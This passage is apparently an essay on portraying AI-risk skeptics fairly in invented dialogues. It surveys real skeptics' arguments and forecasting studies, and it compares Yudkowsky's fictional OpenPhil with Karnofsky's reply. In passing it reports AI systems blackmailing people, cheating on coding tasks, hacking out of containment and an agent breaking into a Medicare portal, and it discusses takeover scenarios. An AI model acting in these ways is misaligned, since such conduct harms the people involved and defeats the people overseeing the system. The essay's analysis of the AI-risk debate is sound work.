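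Another risk with named characters is that an invented answer can seem more authentic than the person's own words. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 Turbo impersonated speakers from the BBC debate program *Question Time*. The model had only the question and a short biography, but its answers came across as more authentic than what the speakers had really said. Real people digress and answer the wrong question, so an author who tidies up a named skeptic's way of talking could make the character more believable but less accurate.

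Length makes imitation harder, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. Suppose an invented skeptic speaks ten times, and each turn has a 64% chance of passing, like the Leavers' imitations of Remainers on the relative criterion. If the turns pass or fail independently, the chance that all ten pass is 0.64^10, or about 1%. The chance is about 0.2% at the vaccine rate of 54%, and about 3% at the veganism rate of 71%. For an even chance of passing all ten, each turn would need to pass about 93% of the time.

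But the turns in a dialogue are unlikely to be independent, because the same author writes all of them. An author who understands skeptics well will tend to get most turns right, while one who has misunderstood the central objection will keep getting it wrong. At the extreme, if 64% of authors passed every turn and the rest failed every turn, the pass rate would be 64% both for a single turn and for all ten together. In a less extreme case, half of authors pass each turn 90% of the time and the other half 38% of the time. The average for a single turn is still 64%, but about 17% of dialogues pass on all ten.

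The turns also affect one another. If the skeptic wrongly grants a premise in the third turn, the next several replies may follow sensibly from it, yet no real skeptic would need to make them. Later turns are probably also harder to imitate, because many people know the usual first argument for a view they reject, but fewer know how its holders respond to the usual answer.

Requiring a real skeptic to accept all ten of a character's turns is too strict, because real skeptics disagree with each other. If other skeptics accepted 75% of what a sincere skeptic said, and each turn were independent, that person would have all ten turns accepted only about 6% of the time. A character who gets seven of ten turns accepted may therefore be doing as well as a real skeptic would.

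## What do real skeptics of AI risk argue?

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker refused in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He still thinks most scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity are preposterous. Alexander puts the chance of that outcome at between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). But the letter's subtitle calls the dangers of AI real, so an invented Pinker who saw no danger would be a straw man. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), written in the late novelist's voice, also finds that both men think AI is dangerous, want it regulated and oppose a ban.

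The positions below all had named defenders in 2025 or 2026. Some of them conflict, and some skeptics hold several at once.

### Powerful AI is further off

In November 2026 Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the April 2025 forecast *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity in 2030. Erdil says in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that they differ mainly over the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays fixed while AI systems do AI research. That research produces better AI systems, which make better use of the same chips, and the loop continues until it yields perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence for it is too thin, while Kokotajlo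 gives it more than 50%.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted them on his podcast, expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot. Erdil gives such an explosion a 20% chance, so evidence four times as likely in a world heading for one as in a world that isn't would bring him to even odds. His median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. An invented skeptic who says machines will never do such things would misrepresent his view.

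Other people doubt that AI can automate AI research at all. Cindy Wu objected on X that an AI can only improve its score on a measure that somebody has defined. Wu thinks most of the work of building general intelligence is turning fuzzy ideas into measures that a system can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar game. He adds that methods invented for one task tend to help with others. For example, a design built for translation turned out to be good at generating images.

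### Institutions will slow the effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But they think how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. For example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Many skeptics stop at that objection, while Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing and how regulators would have to change.

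They also doubt that AI can yet do research when there is no clear way to check the result. They had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, so they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

Kapoor and colleagues already expect rapid progress, so proving to them that AI will be very capable would not settle much. They think AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics both wrongly treat superintelligence as so powerful that institutions stop mattering. A worried author would do better to argue that an AI could do great harm without anyone adopting it first. For example, slow clinical trials would delay a cure but not an attack with a biological weapon, which is how humanity dies in *AI 2027*. Kapoor and colleagues respond that society's resilience,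 meaning its capacity to withstand harm, should become central to managing AI risk, and they call it the most neglected defense today.

### Today's models are good evidence about later ones

Erdil also helped write *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded the startup Mechanize, and they begin the reply by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

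Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. They think that just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream, nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it has power. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. Barnett and colleagues think a person's upbringing is a closer comparison. Someone raised where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

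They also argue that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and rarely catch it plotting against them. In their analogy, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies could be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They add that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them.

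Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method fails once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because engineers then get only one try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut off but unable to take over the world. If they are right, developers can find and correct problems while mistakes are still survivable.

A dialogue only about how today's models behave would miss this disagreement. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), evhub, an Anthropic researcher, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. evhub would even find it a close call whether to trust the considered values of one model, Claude 3 Opus, or those of a typical human.

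Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in cases where AI has blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks and praised Hitler. In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues answer that such behavior is all too human, and usually rare. A reader of the essay replied that a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, because they would have preferences other people don't share. If so, showing that AI resembles us isn't enough to show that it is safe.

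### The case for doom can't be tested

In the same essay, Barnett and colleagues also object that no observation seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Under that theory, a model that behaves badly is showing its alien drives, and one that behaves well has been trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about earlier systems that could turn out wrong, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They complain that the book instead offers parables and a dialogue between two aliens. Pinker similarly objects to numerical odds of extinction, calling them "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins.

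One reader of the essay answered that logical arguments are evidence too, and that there are good reasons to expect some dangerous behavior to appear only in very capable systems. The reader added that when researchers produce such behavior in a weaker model, skeptics dismiss the experiment as artificial. That complaint is fair against anyone who asks for demonstrations and then rejects every one. But if no result would have counted against the theory, the complaint doesn't help anyone judge how likely the danger is.

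The essay's two arguments are in some tension, because a theory that predicts nothing can't be refuted by the good behavior of today's models. Barnett and colleagues avoid the contradiction by saying that the theory most naturally predicts plotting, but that when plotting fails to appear, its defenders say the theory never required it. An author who compressed this into one line could easily make the skeptic look muddled.

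### Intelligence isn't a single quantity

Pinker's letter lists four arguments. The first, which Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), is that believers in doom treat intelligence as an amount of power and extend a line from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

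Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that his argument depends only on this. He cites research that found abilities are correlated in rats, primates and birds, and says the same holds across generations of AI. His reply is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing, but a weaker one to Pinker's point about experiments, because a system can be better than people at everything and still have to wait for laboratory results.

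The linguist Emily Bender rejects the vocabulary of the debate. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and notes that it now covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, face matching and chatbots. She says it has been a marketing term since the 1950s, when John McCarthy and his colleagues used it to appeal to a funder. A skeptic with her views would object if another character began "suppose we build a superintelligence", but many invented skeptics don't object.

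### Other harms come first

Some people called skeptics criticize AI companies more harshly than many of those who fear extinction do. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) takes an OpenAI agent's break-in to a Medicare portal as a sign that the real danger is mundane, and thinks the labs make that danger worse by fixating on a coming machine god. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) object to harms they consider built into the systems and the companies behind them. They regard support for "responsible" use as an untenable middle ground.

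Matthew Butterick is a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in copyright suits over AI. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he calls stories about rogue AIs designing a supervirus "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they don't help with realistic policy. But he finds it plausible that AIs will hack their way out of containment, and says this is already happening. In 2024 he wrote that a catastrophe from failed alignment was much more likely than one from a malignant machine. A dialogue that had him deny that AI could cause a catastrophe would misrepresent his view.

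A higher estimate of the chance of extinction may matter less to these writers than how attention to extinction affects everything else. They might object much less if they were convinced that the same inspections and laws would deal with both extinction and other harms.

### Delay has costs

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but warn that preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks progress. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

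The strength of this argument depends on how much risk a delay would remove. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that waiting a year costs a million lives because cures arrive late, while a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. Counting only those lives, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% could still oppose the delay, but would have to think it removes less than an eighth of that risk. Many would say it does, perhaps because they expect other countries to carry on or think developers learn safety mainly by building. An author whose skeptic mentions only the million lives leaves out the claim that delay would remove little of the risk.

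### The positions compared

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts people's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral. Under that scheme, Bender disputes a definition, Barnett and colleagues dispute a claim about what training causes, and people who weigh the downsides of delay are partly making a moral judgment. Evidence that settles one of these disputes may be irrelevant to another. The lines in the last column are invented.

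| Position | Crux | A line its holders would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is further off | Can AI speed up AI research enormously without more chips or data? | Machines will never match human experts. |
| Institutions will slow the effects | Can AI change the world without waiting for organizations to adopt it? | AI is a passing fad. |
| Today's models are good evidence | Will developers be able to correct AIs that can sometimes resist control but can't take over? | No AI has ever misbehaved. |
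| The case for doom can't be tested | Does the theory make risky predictions about AI that people can test now? | Nothing could convince me that AI is dangerous. |
| Intelligence isn't a single quantity | Do abilities keep improving together, well past the human level? | AI isn't getting better at anything. |
| Other harms come first | Does attention to extinction get in the way of dealing with other harms? | We can trust the AI companies. |
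| Delay has costs | How much risk does a delay remove, compared with the benefits it postpones? | New technology always turns out well. |

Some arguments against the worriers don't fit the table. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers people who think AI companies warn of extinction to advertise their products, distract from present harms or get their smaller competitors banned. He attributes these theories to "cynical commentators" but names none in his summary, so readers can't check whether he has been fair. The theories are also about companies' motives, which don't settle whether the warnings are true, since a company could profit from a true warning.

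### What surveys and forecasters add

Alexander argues against the corporate theory by citing a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, who had presented at major conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is now two years old, and people who worry about a subject may be more likely to answer questions about it. Still, it suggests that many experts would disagree with an invented skeptic who claims to speak for "the experts" and calls the risk negligible. It provides much less evidence about why the other respondents gave lower odds.

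*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an experiment from April and May 2023. It is a better source on the skeptics' reasons, though its forecasts are now out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the other two were experts on AI risk or related fields. The worried participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them. Over eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts, argued online and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

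| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being | 30% | 40% |

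The skeptics were slightly more confident than the worried group that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. They doubted that it would soon take over from humans, that it would often develop deadly goals, that killing everyone would be easy even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond badly to the danger. Some thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe harm. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were nearly as pessimistic as the worried group's. Many considered even their own low forecasts worryingly high. A dialogue whose skeptic denies that AI will ever outperform people would misrepresent most of this group.

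To go from a 0.12% chance of catastrophe to 20%, a skeptic would have needed evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. The participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might bring the groups together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but even that would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The groups also wanted different evidence, with the worried participants' top questions mostly about alignment research and the skeptics' about lethal technologies and AI that harmfully seeks power. An author who assumes a skeptic would be persuaded by the same evidence as the author will therefore probably choose the wrong evidence.

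Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the gap to starting assumptions. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a smarter species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. One reader of the results suggested that the worried group relies on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past has more to explain. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had barely changed the views of people chosen for their forecasting records.

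According to Rosenberg and colleagues, each group could summarize the other's arguments well. But a reader who compared the summaries noticed that the skeptics had left out the first point in the worried group's own summary, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. If people can miss an opponent's leading point after weeks of conversation, an author who has only read the opponent's essays can easily do the same.

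### Skeptics change, and so does the evidence

Skeptics' views depend partly on what AI can do when they state them. The 2023 project followed a larger forecasting tournament by the same institute, in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that did occur. That error makes their numbers a poor guide to what well-informed skeptics would say today. It doesn't show that their forecast of catastrophe was also too low, since they had expected powerful AI and doubted the later steps.

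Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about timing in November 2026 and now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness.

Patel still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. But AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a machine can check, so he now expects systems that are narrowly good at it to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. A character who said in the spring of 2026 that superintelligence must be far off because models can't learn on the job would have represented Patel fairly. By December,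 Patel would still agree that models can't learn on the job, but would dispute that superintelligence must therefore be far off.

Pinker has kept his position, but some of his examples are out of date. Alexander recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 later did. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. Alexander, who selected these remarks, is an opponent of Pinker's view. But an author who had Pinker use the trophy example in a dialogue today would be refuting an outdated example without addressing his argument that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms.

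Writers who stress institutions have changed their views less. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were starting an organization that would, among other things, measure progress toward AI that improves itself. They still expect institutions to set the pace, so a character based on the 2025 essay would have the right crux but might seem less interested in self-improving AI than they now are.

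The claim that today's models are good evidence needs the most care with dates. In their November 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues named flattery and cheating on tasks as behavior that pointed to the most plausible future risks. Since then, an OpenAI agent has broken into the Medicare portal that Korman describes. A skeptic could say that developers will find the cause and prevent a repeat, as they have with other failures, or could reconsider how reassuring the record is. An invented skeptic who cites the record without mentioning the break-in might still resemble a real one from late 2025.

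## What happened when a real organisation answered its fictional double?

In December 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, in which a character representing the grantmaker Open Philanthropy speaks at length. Karnofsky, who ran the real organization, published an answer the same month. Readers can therefore compare the character's lines with the report the character defends and with Karnofsky's own views.

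Like Open Philanthropy itself, the character called OpenPhil accepts that AI is dangerous but disagrees with Yudkowsky about when human-level AI will arrive. The dialogue attacks a 2020 report on that question by Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy.

Alexander explains Cotra's method in *Biological Anchors* (2022). She wanted to know when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she used six rough guesses based on biology, called anchors. Three start from the speed of the human brain, about 10^15 operations per second, and estimate the computation needed to train a neural network to match it. They range from 10^30 to 10^36 operations, depending on how long the network must run before it gets feedback on its performance.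 The lowest anchor, 10^24, is the computation one brain performs while growing up. The highest, 10^41, is all the computation animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. The sixth, based on the size of the human genome, is 10^33, which would have cost ten quadrillion dollars at 2020 prices. But Cotra expected chips to get cheaper, training methods to get more efficient and companies to spend more. After weighting the anchors by plausibility, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

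In the dialogue, the character Eliezer calls all comparisons with the brain's computation useless for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. He says the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks AI will differ from the brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy, so the brain's computation is no better a guide to timing than its power consumption.

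### What Yudkowsky admits to inventing

Yudkowsky signals that the dialogue is invented. When the character Eliezer first speaks, in 1988, Yudkowsky notes that he was really eight years old at the time. He labels both speakers "actual" in a real conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Only one of OpenPhil's speaker labels includes the word "Imaginary", but a reader who has got that far is unlikely to mistake OpenPhil's other lines for quotations.

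At one point Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know what OpenPhil would say. Cotra had assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given task every two or three years. The character Eliezer objects that, if so, the methods of 2006 should be able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players a decade later. OpenPhil answers that its model fits the past very well. Eliezer asks how, and in place of a reply Yudkowsky writes a note that he can't predict one. Eliezer then says that the argument hasn't convinced him.

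That is a good joke, and more honest than a made-up answer, but Cotra did have an answer and gave part of it in the comments. Her figures are for a team of good researchers who start in a given year, buy as much computing power as they need and work on the problem for perhaps two to five years. Such a team could invent new methods, whereas Eliezer's test allows only methods that already existed. She thought the team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computing power, though she wasn't sure how much more.

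### The character, the report and Karnofsky

About half of Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* is quotation. He says he quotes at length because he is often surprised by how badly people mischaracterize the work they criticize, and he wants to avoid doing the same. Much of the argument is about whether Cotra's estimate is a soft upper bound, meaning a date by which AI will probably have arrived, either by the route she describes or a faster one.

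| Point | OpenPhil, the character | Cotra's report, as Karnofsky quotes it | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on current training methods | Large neural networks with enormous training runs are obviously the "best and only way" to turn computation into intelligence. | The model estimates when one route will become affordable. Somebody may find a cheaper one first, perhaps through a different kind of AI. | Very different methods are a distinct possibility, but it would be wrong to expect them confidently by 2040. |
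| The estimate as a soft upper bound | Asks whether the calculation gives at least a soft upper bound, and presses the point again later. | Cheaper routes could make the dates too late, but other factors push the other way, so the result is a rough central estimate. | The soft upper bound is his best explanation, for skeptics, of why the method is valuable. |
| Contempt for Moravec's forecast | Moravec overlooked something very obvious, perhaps because he wanted to believe that AI would come soon. | Karnofsky quotes nothing from it about Moravec. | The forecast was impressively good for its kind, though he would have chosen a somewhat later date. |

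The character is least faithful on training methods. Cotra calculated the cost of training an AI with methods like today's, and OpenPhil is right to call this a key assumption of her calculation. But she was estimating when those methods could produce AI, without predicting that they would be the ones used, and she includes a section on what happens if AI arrives by a different path. In the dialogue, OpenPhil can't imagine a different path and speaks of the "best and only way". Readers will recognise the character's remark that 2007 was "before time actually got started" as an exaggeration, but they could easily believe that Open Philanthropy had made the "best and only way" claim.

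The character handles the soft upper bound much better than Karnofsky acknowledges. Karnofsky writes that, as far as he can tell, only one part of the dialogue addresses the idea. In the exchange he quotes, Eliezer answers that the method Cotra describes would probably never produce human-level intelligence, however much computation it had.

But OpenPhil later returns to the subject with a better argument. If Cotra's route would work, faster routes can only bring the date forward, so her estimate is a soft upper bound and probably too late. If the route might fail, her estimate isn't a bound, but Eliezer also can't call it predictably too late. Eliezer concedes that "there's some justice to that", now that he has come to write this part of the dialogue. He now says that we can learn very little about timing from the biological estimate, and that he thinks Open Philanthropy's dates are too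 late on the basis of his own model.

Karnofsky's careful reply doesn't discuss the point where the fictional OpenPhil made its author change position, which invented skeptics rarely do. Alexander, who summarized the dialogue two months later, called a related reply from the character "pretty strong". It argued that a new kind of AI might need more computation than today's methods, not less. As Alexander notes, Moravec had expected AI too early.

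Karnofsky's quotations also support one of Eliezer's complaints. Eliezer says that Open Philanthropy treats errors in either direction as equally likely, and so treats an unstable number as a good median. Cotra considered whether her estimates were more likely to be too late, but in the end read them as neither particularly conservative nor particularly aggressive. Karnofsky stresses the soft upper bound more than she did, so a character based only on her report would have some reason to sound less sure of it than he does.

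The contempt for Moravec is harder to check, because the evidence against it is Karnofsky's description of his own attitude, though he is in a good position to know it. He says that in 1990 he and Cotra would probably have expected AI somewhat later than Moravec did, mainly because they put a burden of proof on bold forecasts, not because they would have thought his method silly. In the dialogue, the contempt also lets Eliezer be generous to Moravec by patiently explaining that nobody in 1988 could have known how much computation future AI would spend on training. Readers learn some real history from this, but they are also told that Open Philanthropy looks down on its predecessors, which Karnofsky denies.

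Yudkowsky also has the character introduce the report as "Very Serious" and say that the leadership takes it Very Seriously. Karnofsky called this pretty misleading. Open Philanthropy had announced the report on LessWrong as a draft for comment, and it was still a set of Google documents when Karnofsky replied.

Karnofsky didn't mention another fault, which is that OpenPhil doesn't object to some advice Eliezer gives near the end. Eliezer suggests that people who insist on using biology could treat the computation used by evolution and the computation used by one brain as two ends of a scale, and notice that AI research is moving from the first toward the second. Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, pointed out in the comments that Cotra had already done this. She had an anchor near each end, put most of her probability in between, and assumed a rate at which better methods would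 reduce the computation needed. Kokotajlo thought that rate was too slow, which is a real criticism of the report. By letting Eliezer's advice pass as new, OpenPhil makes the report look cruder than it was.

### A pattern of reasoning, and its defenders

One reader defended the dialogue by saying that Cotra's report was only an example. The dialogue's full title refers to biology-inspired timelines in general, and the dialogue covers three. Moravec estimates the computation that one brain uses, "Somebody on the Internet" then estimates the computation that evolution used, and OpenPhil estimates the computation needed to train a network as large as a brain. The later two each think the previous forecaster measured the wrong thing. According to this reader, Yudkowsky's point is that evolution and human researchers search for intelligent designs so differently that the computation one needs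 can't reveal how much the other needs. Karnofsky answered that the comparison with evolution was a minor part of the report, which used it mainly as an upper bound. He added that the computation one process used can be a reasonable guess at the most that a very different process will need.

In early 2026, Alexander passed on an observation from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, in *Open Thread 422* that gives the general criticism some support. Cotra had judged how far AI methods fell short of the brain partly by comparing other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph noticed that most of these comparisons would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later, however good AI methods were at the time. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this. The observation resembles Eliezer's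 complaint that the timing depends on how much researchers know, which can't be learned from biology.

The defense supports Yudkowsky's argument well but does little to justify his OpenPhil character. If he wanted to criticize a pattern of reasoning, he could have given OpenPhil's lines to a character with an invented name, like Humbali. A character named after a real organization should represent it accurately, even when its views are only an example of a broader pattern.

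Yudkowsky did take care to distinguish Humbali from Open Philanthropy. Humbali insists that anyone unsure of their own forecast should move it toward Open Philanthropy's, which he regards as everyone's natural starting point. At the end, OpenPhil asks whether Eliezer means that "we argue like Humbali". Eliezer says no, and that he based the point on one person he had met recently. He compares Humbali to people who defend Eliezer's institute with arguments that Eliezer rejects. Karnofsky accepted the distinction and said he sympathized with Yudkowsky's annoyance at people like Humbali.

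The disclaimer comes very late, though, after Humbali has spent many paragraphs defending Open Philanthropy's dates with terrible arguments. Readers may remember who won the argument better than they remember the disclaimer. One reader felt that Yudkowsky had made the character stupid on purpose to slip in a conclusion that would otherwise look much weaker. Another enjoyed the writing but felt that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man.

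### What Moravec's book says

Moravec had no one like Karnofsky to answer for him, so readers checked his book. The dialogue's Moravec begins by saying that *Mind Children* projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". In one passage that readers found, the real Moravec predicts that a computer with the brain's processing power will cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Another passage has the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, counting from 1988. Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with her report, called the portrait uncharitable and thought Yudkowsky had most likely misread the book. To him, Moravec seemed to expect AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030.

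The difference between 2010 and 2028 could matter a good deal to the argument, because Eliezer treats Moravec's forecast as the first failure of a trick that never works. A forecast of 2010 did fail, but 2028 is close to what many forecasters expect now. If Moravec's date was 2028, Eliezer could still say that he reasoned badly, but would lose his first example of a wrong answer.

When Yudkowsky replied, the discussion was about something Moravec had written in 1998. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was ten years after *Mind Children*, and that Moravec might have updated his argument after seeing his earlier prediction start to look less likely. That is a fair answer about the 1998 text, but it doesn't address the passages from *Mind Children*, which date from 1988.

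Karnofsky seems to have treated the fictional Moravec's forecast as the real one. He praises a "1988 prediction of 2010-2020", and in the dialogue Moravec starts with 2010 and then allows for a ten-year delay. If Karnofsky took the range from the dialogue, he corrected the character who spoke for his own organization but accepted lines invented for Moravec.

Yudkowsky otherwise said little in the comments. He wrote that the dialogue owed more to the person who had thought him arrogant for not moving toward Open Philanthropy's dates than to his recent debates with Christiano and Cotra. The dialogue now ends with a link to Karnofsky's reply, but it still contains the lines Karnofsky objected to, and its OpenPhil character never makes the points he raised.

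### Who speaks for an organization?

In 2025 Yudkowsky wrote about Open Philanthropy's record again, this time without fictional characters. He said he had been telling people privately that the organization, along with much of the effective altruism movement, had overestimated how long AI would take and underestimated the chance of disaster, and that these beliefs had determined where the funding went. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the organization's view. He asked anyone who knew better to prove him wrong.

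He wanted to know whether anyone who expected AI sooner, or thought disaster more likely, had controlled substantial grants or publicity before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Evidence that staff had been free to disagree wouldn't change his mind.

Some of the answers concerned Oxford, which he had also accused. Someone who had run a forecasting exercise there in 2017 with Future of Humanity Institute staff reported the years by which eight people thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI. The years ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. This is good evidence against the charge that Oxford researchers all expected AI to be far off, but it doesn't show who controlled grants at Open Philanthropy.

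Karnofsky's 2021 reply contains evidence for both sides. He expected transformative AI around 2060, even later than Cotra did, which fits Yudkowsky's memory that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI later. But he also knew several people who had read the same report and expected AI within 15 years. In a comment that appears to be his, he added that he often acted as though only 10 to 15 years remained, partly because he thought his work would matter most if that were true. If he made grants on that basis, Yudkowsky's account is at least too simple, but the comment doesn't show whether he did.

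This dispute makes it less clear what a faithful OpenPhil would be, because an organization can publish one view, employ people who hold others, and spend its money as though yet another were true. If staff did tell Yudkowsky that Cotra's report was representative, he had good reason to have OpenPhil defend it. But that doesn't excuse making the character say things the report contradicts, such as that there is only one way to build AI. Nor does it excuse the character's contempt for Hans Moravec, which no one has suggested was a motive for Open Philanthropy's grants.

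### Whether the forecast was right

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander returned to Cotra's report and judged that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, though most of her assumptions had held up well. Companies had built huge data centers, much as she expected, and AI had improved as they did.

Cotra's main mistake was underestimating how fast researchers would find more efficient ways to train AI. She assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but the measured rate was closer to 200%. Over five years, that is a gain of more than 200-fold instead of fourfold. She had relied mainly on a study of an easy image-recognition task, where progress was slower than at the frontier, and then lowered the rate further. She had warned readers that she spent less time on this part than on any other. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of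 the model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

Yudkowsky has a mixed record here. He had expected new kinds of AI to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and Alexander found that no such change had occurred. But Alexander called another part of Yudkowsky's reasoning "basically on the mark", namely that AI would come before 2050 either because current methods worked sooner than Cotra thought or because someone found better ones. Events have favored Karnofsky on whether methods close to those of 2021 could go much further. Eliezer suspected that the exact design behind GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, while Karnofsky thought that something not too far from that design was a strong contender for producing transformative AI.

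The retrospective also bears on a joke in the dialogue. Eliezer cites Platt's law, which holds that people always predict that AI is 30 years away, and teases OpenPhil for having a model with an adjustable number that happens to produce that answer. That number is the rate of improvement in training methods. After the retrospective appeared, one reader suggested that social pressure might have determined the predicted date, and that Cotra would have changed something else if she had got the rate of improvement right. Alexander replied that he believed this less after looking into it, because she had based her figure on almost the only study available.

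None of this settles whether OpenPhil was a fair portrait. Whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2052, Karnofsky will still have admired Moravec's forecast, and Cotra's report will still have discussed other ways of building AI. The OpenPhil line that has aged worst is also one of the most faithful. OpenPhil says that better methods halve the computation needed every two or three years, or roughly 30% a year, which is what Cotra assumed. Because Yudkowsky reported this number correctly, Eliezer's criticism of it identified a real weakness in the report.

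Later retellings can add errors. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander has the fictional OpenPhil defend this number by saying that the model isn't very sensitive to it. The character says nothing like this in the dialogue, and four years later Alexander found that this number had done the most damage.

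## Do the unnamed skeptics argue as real ones would?

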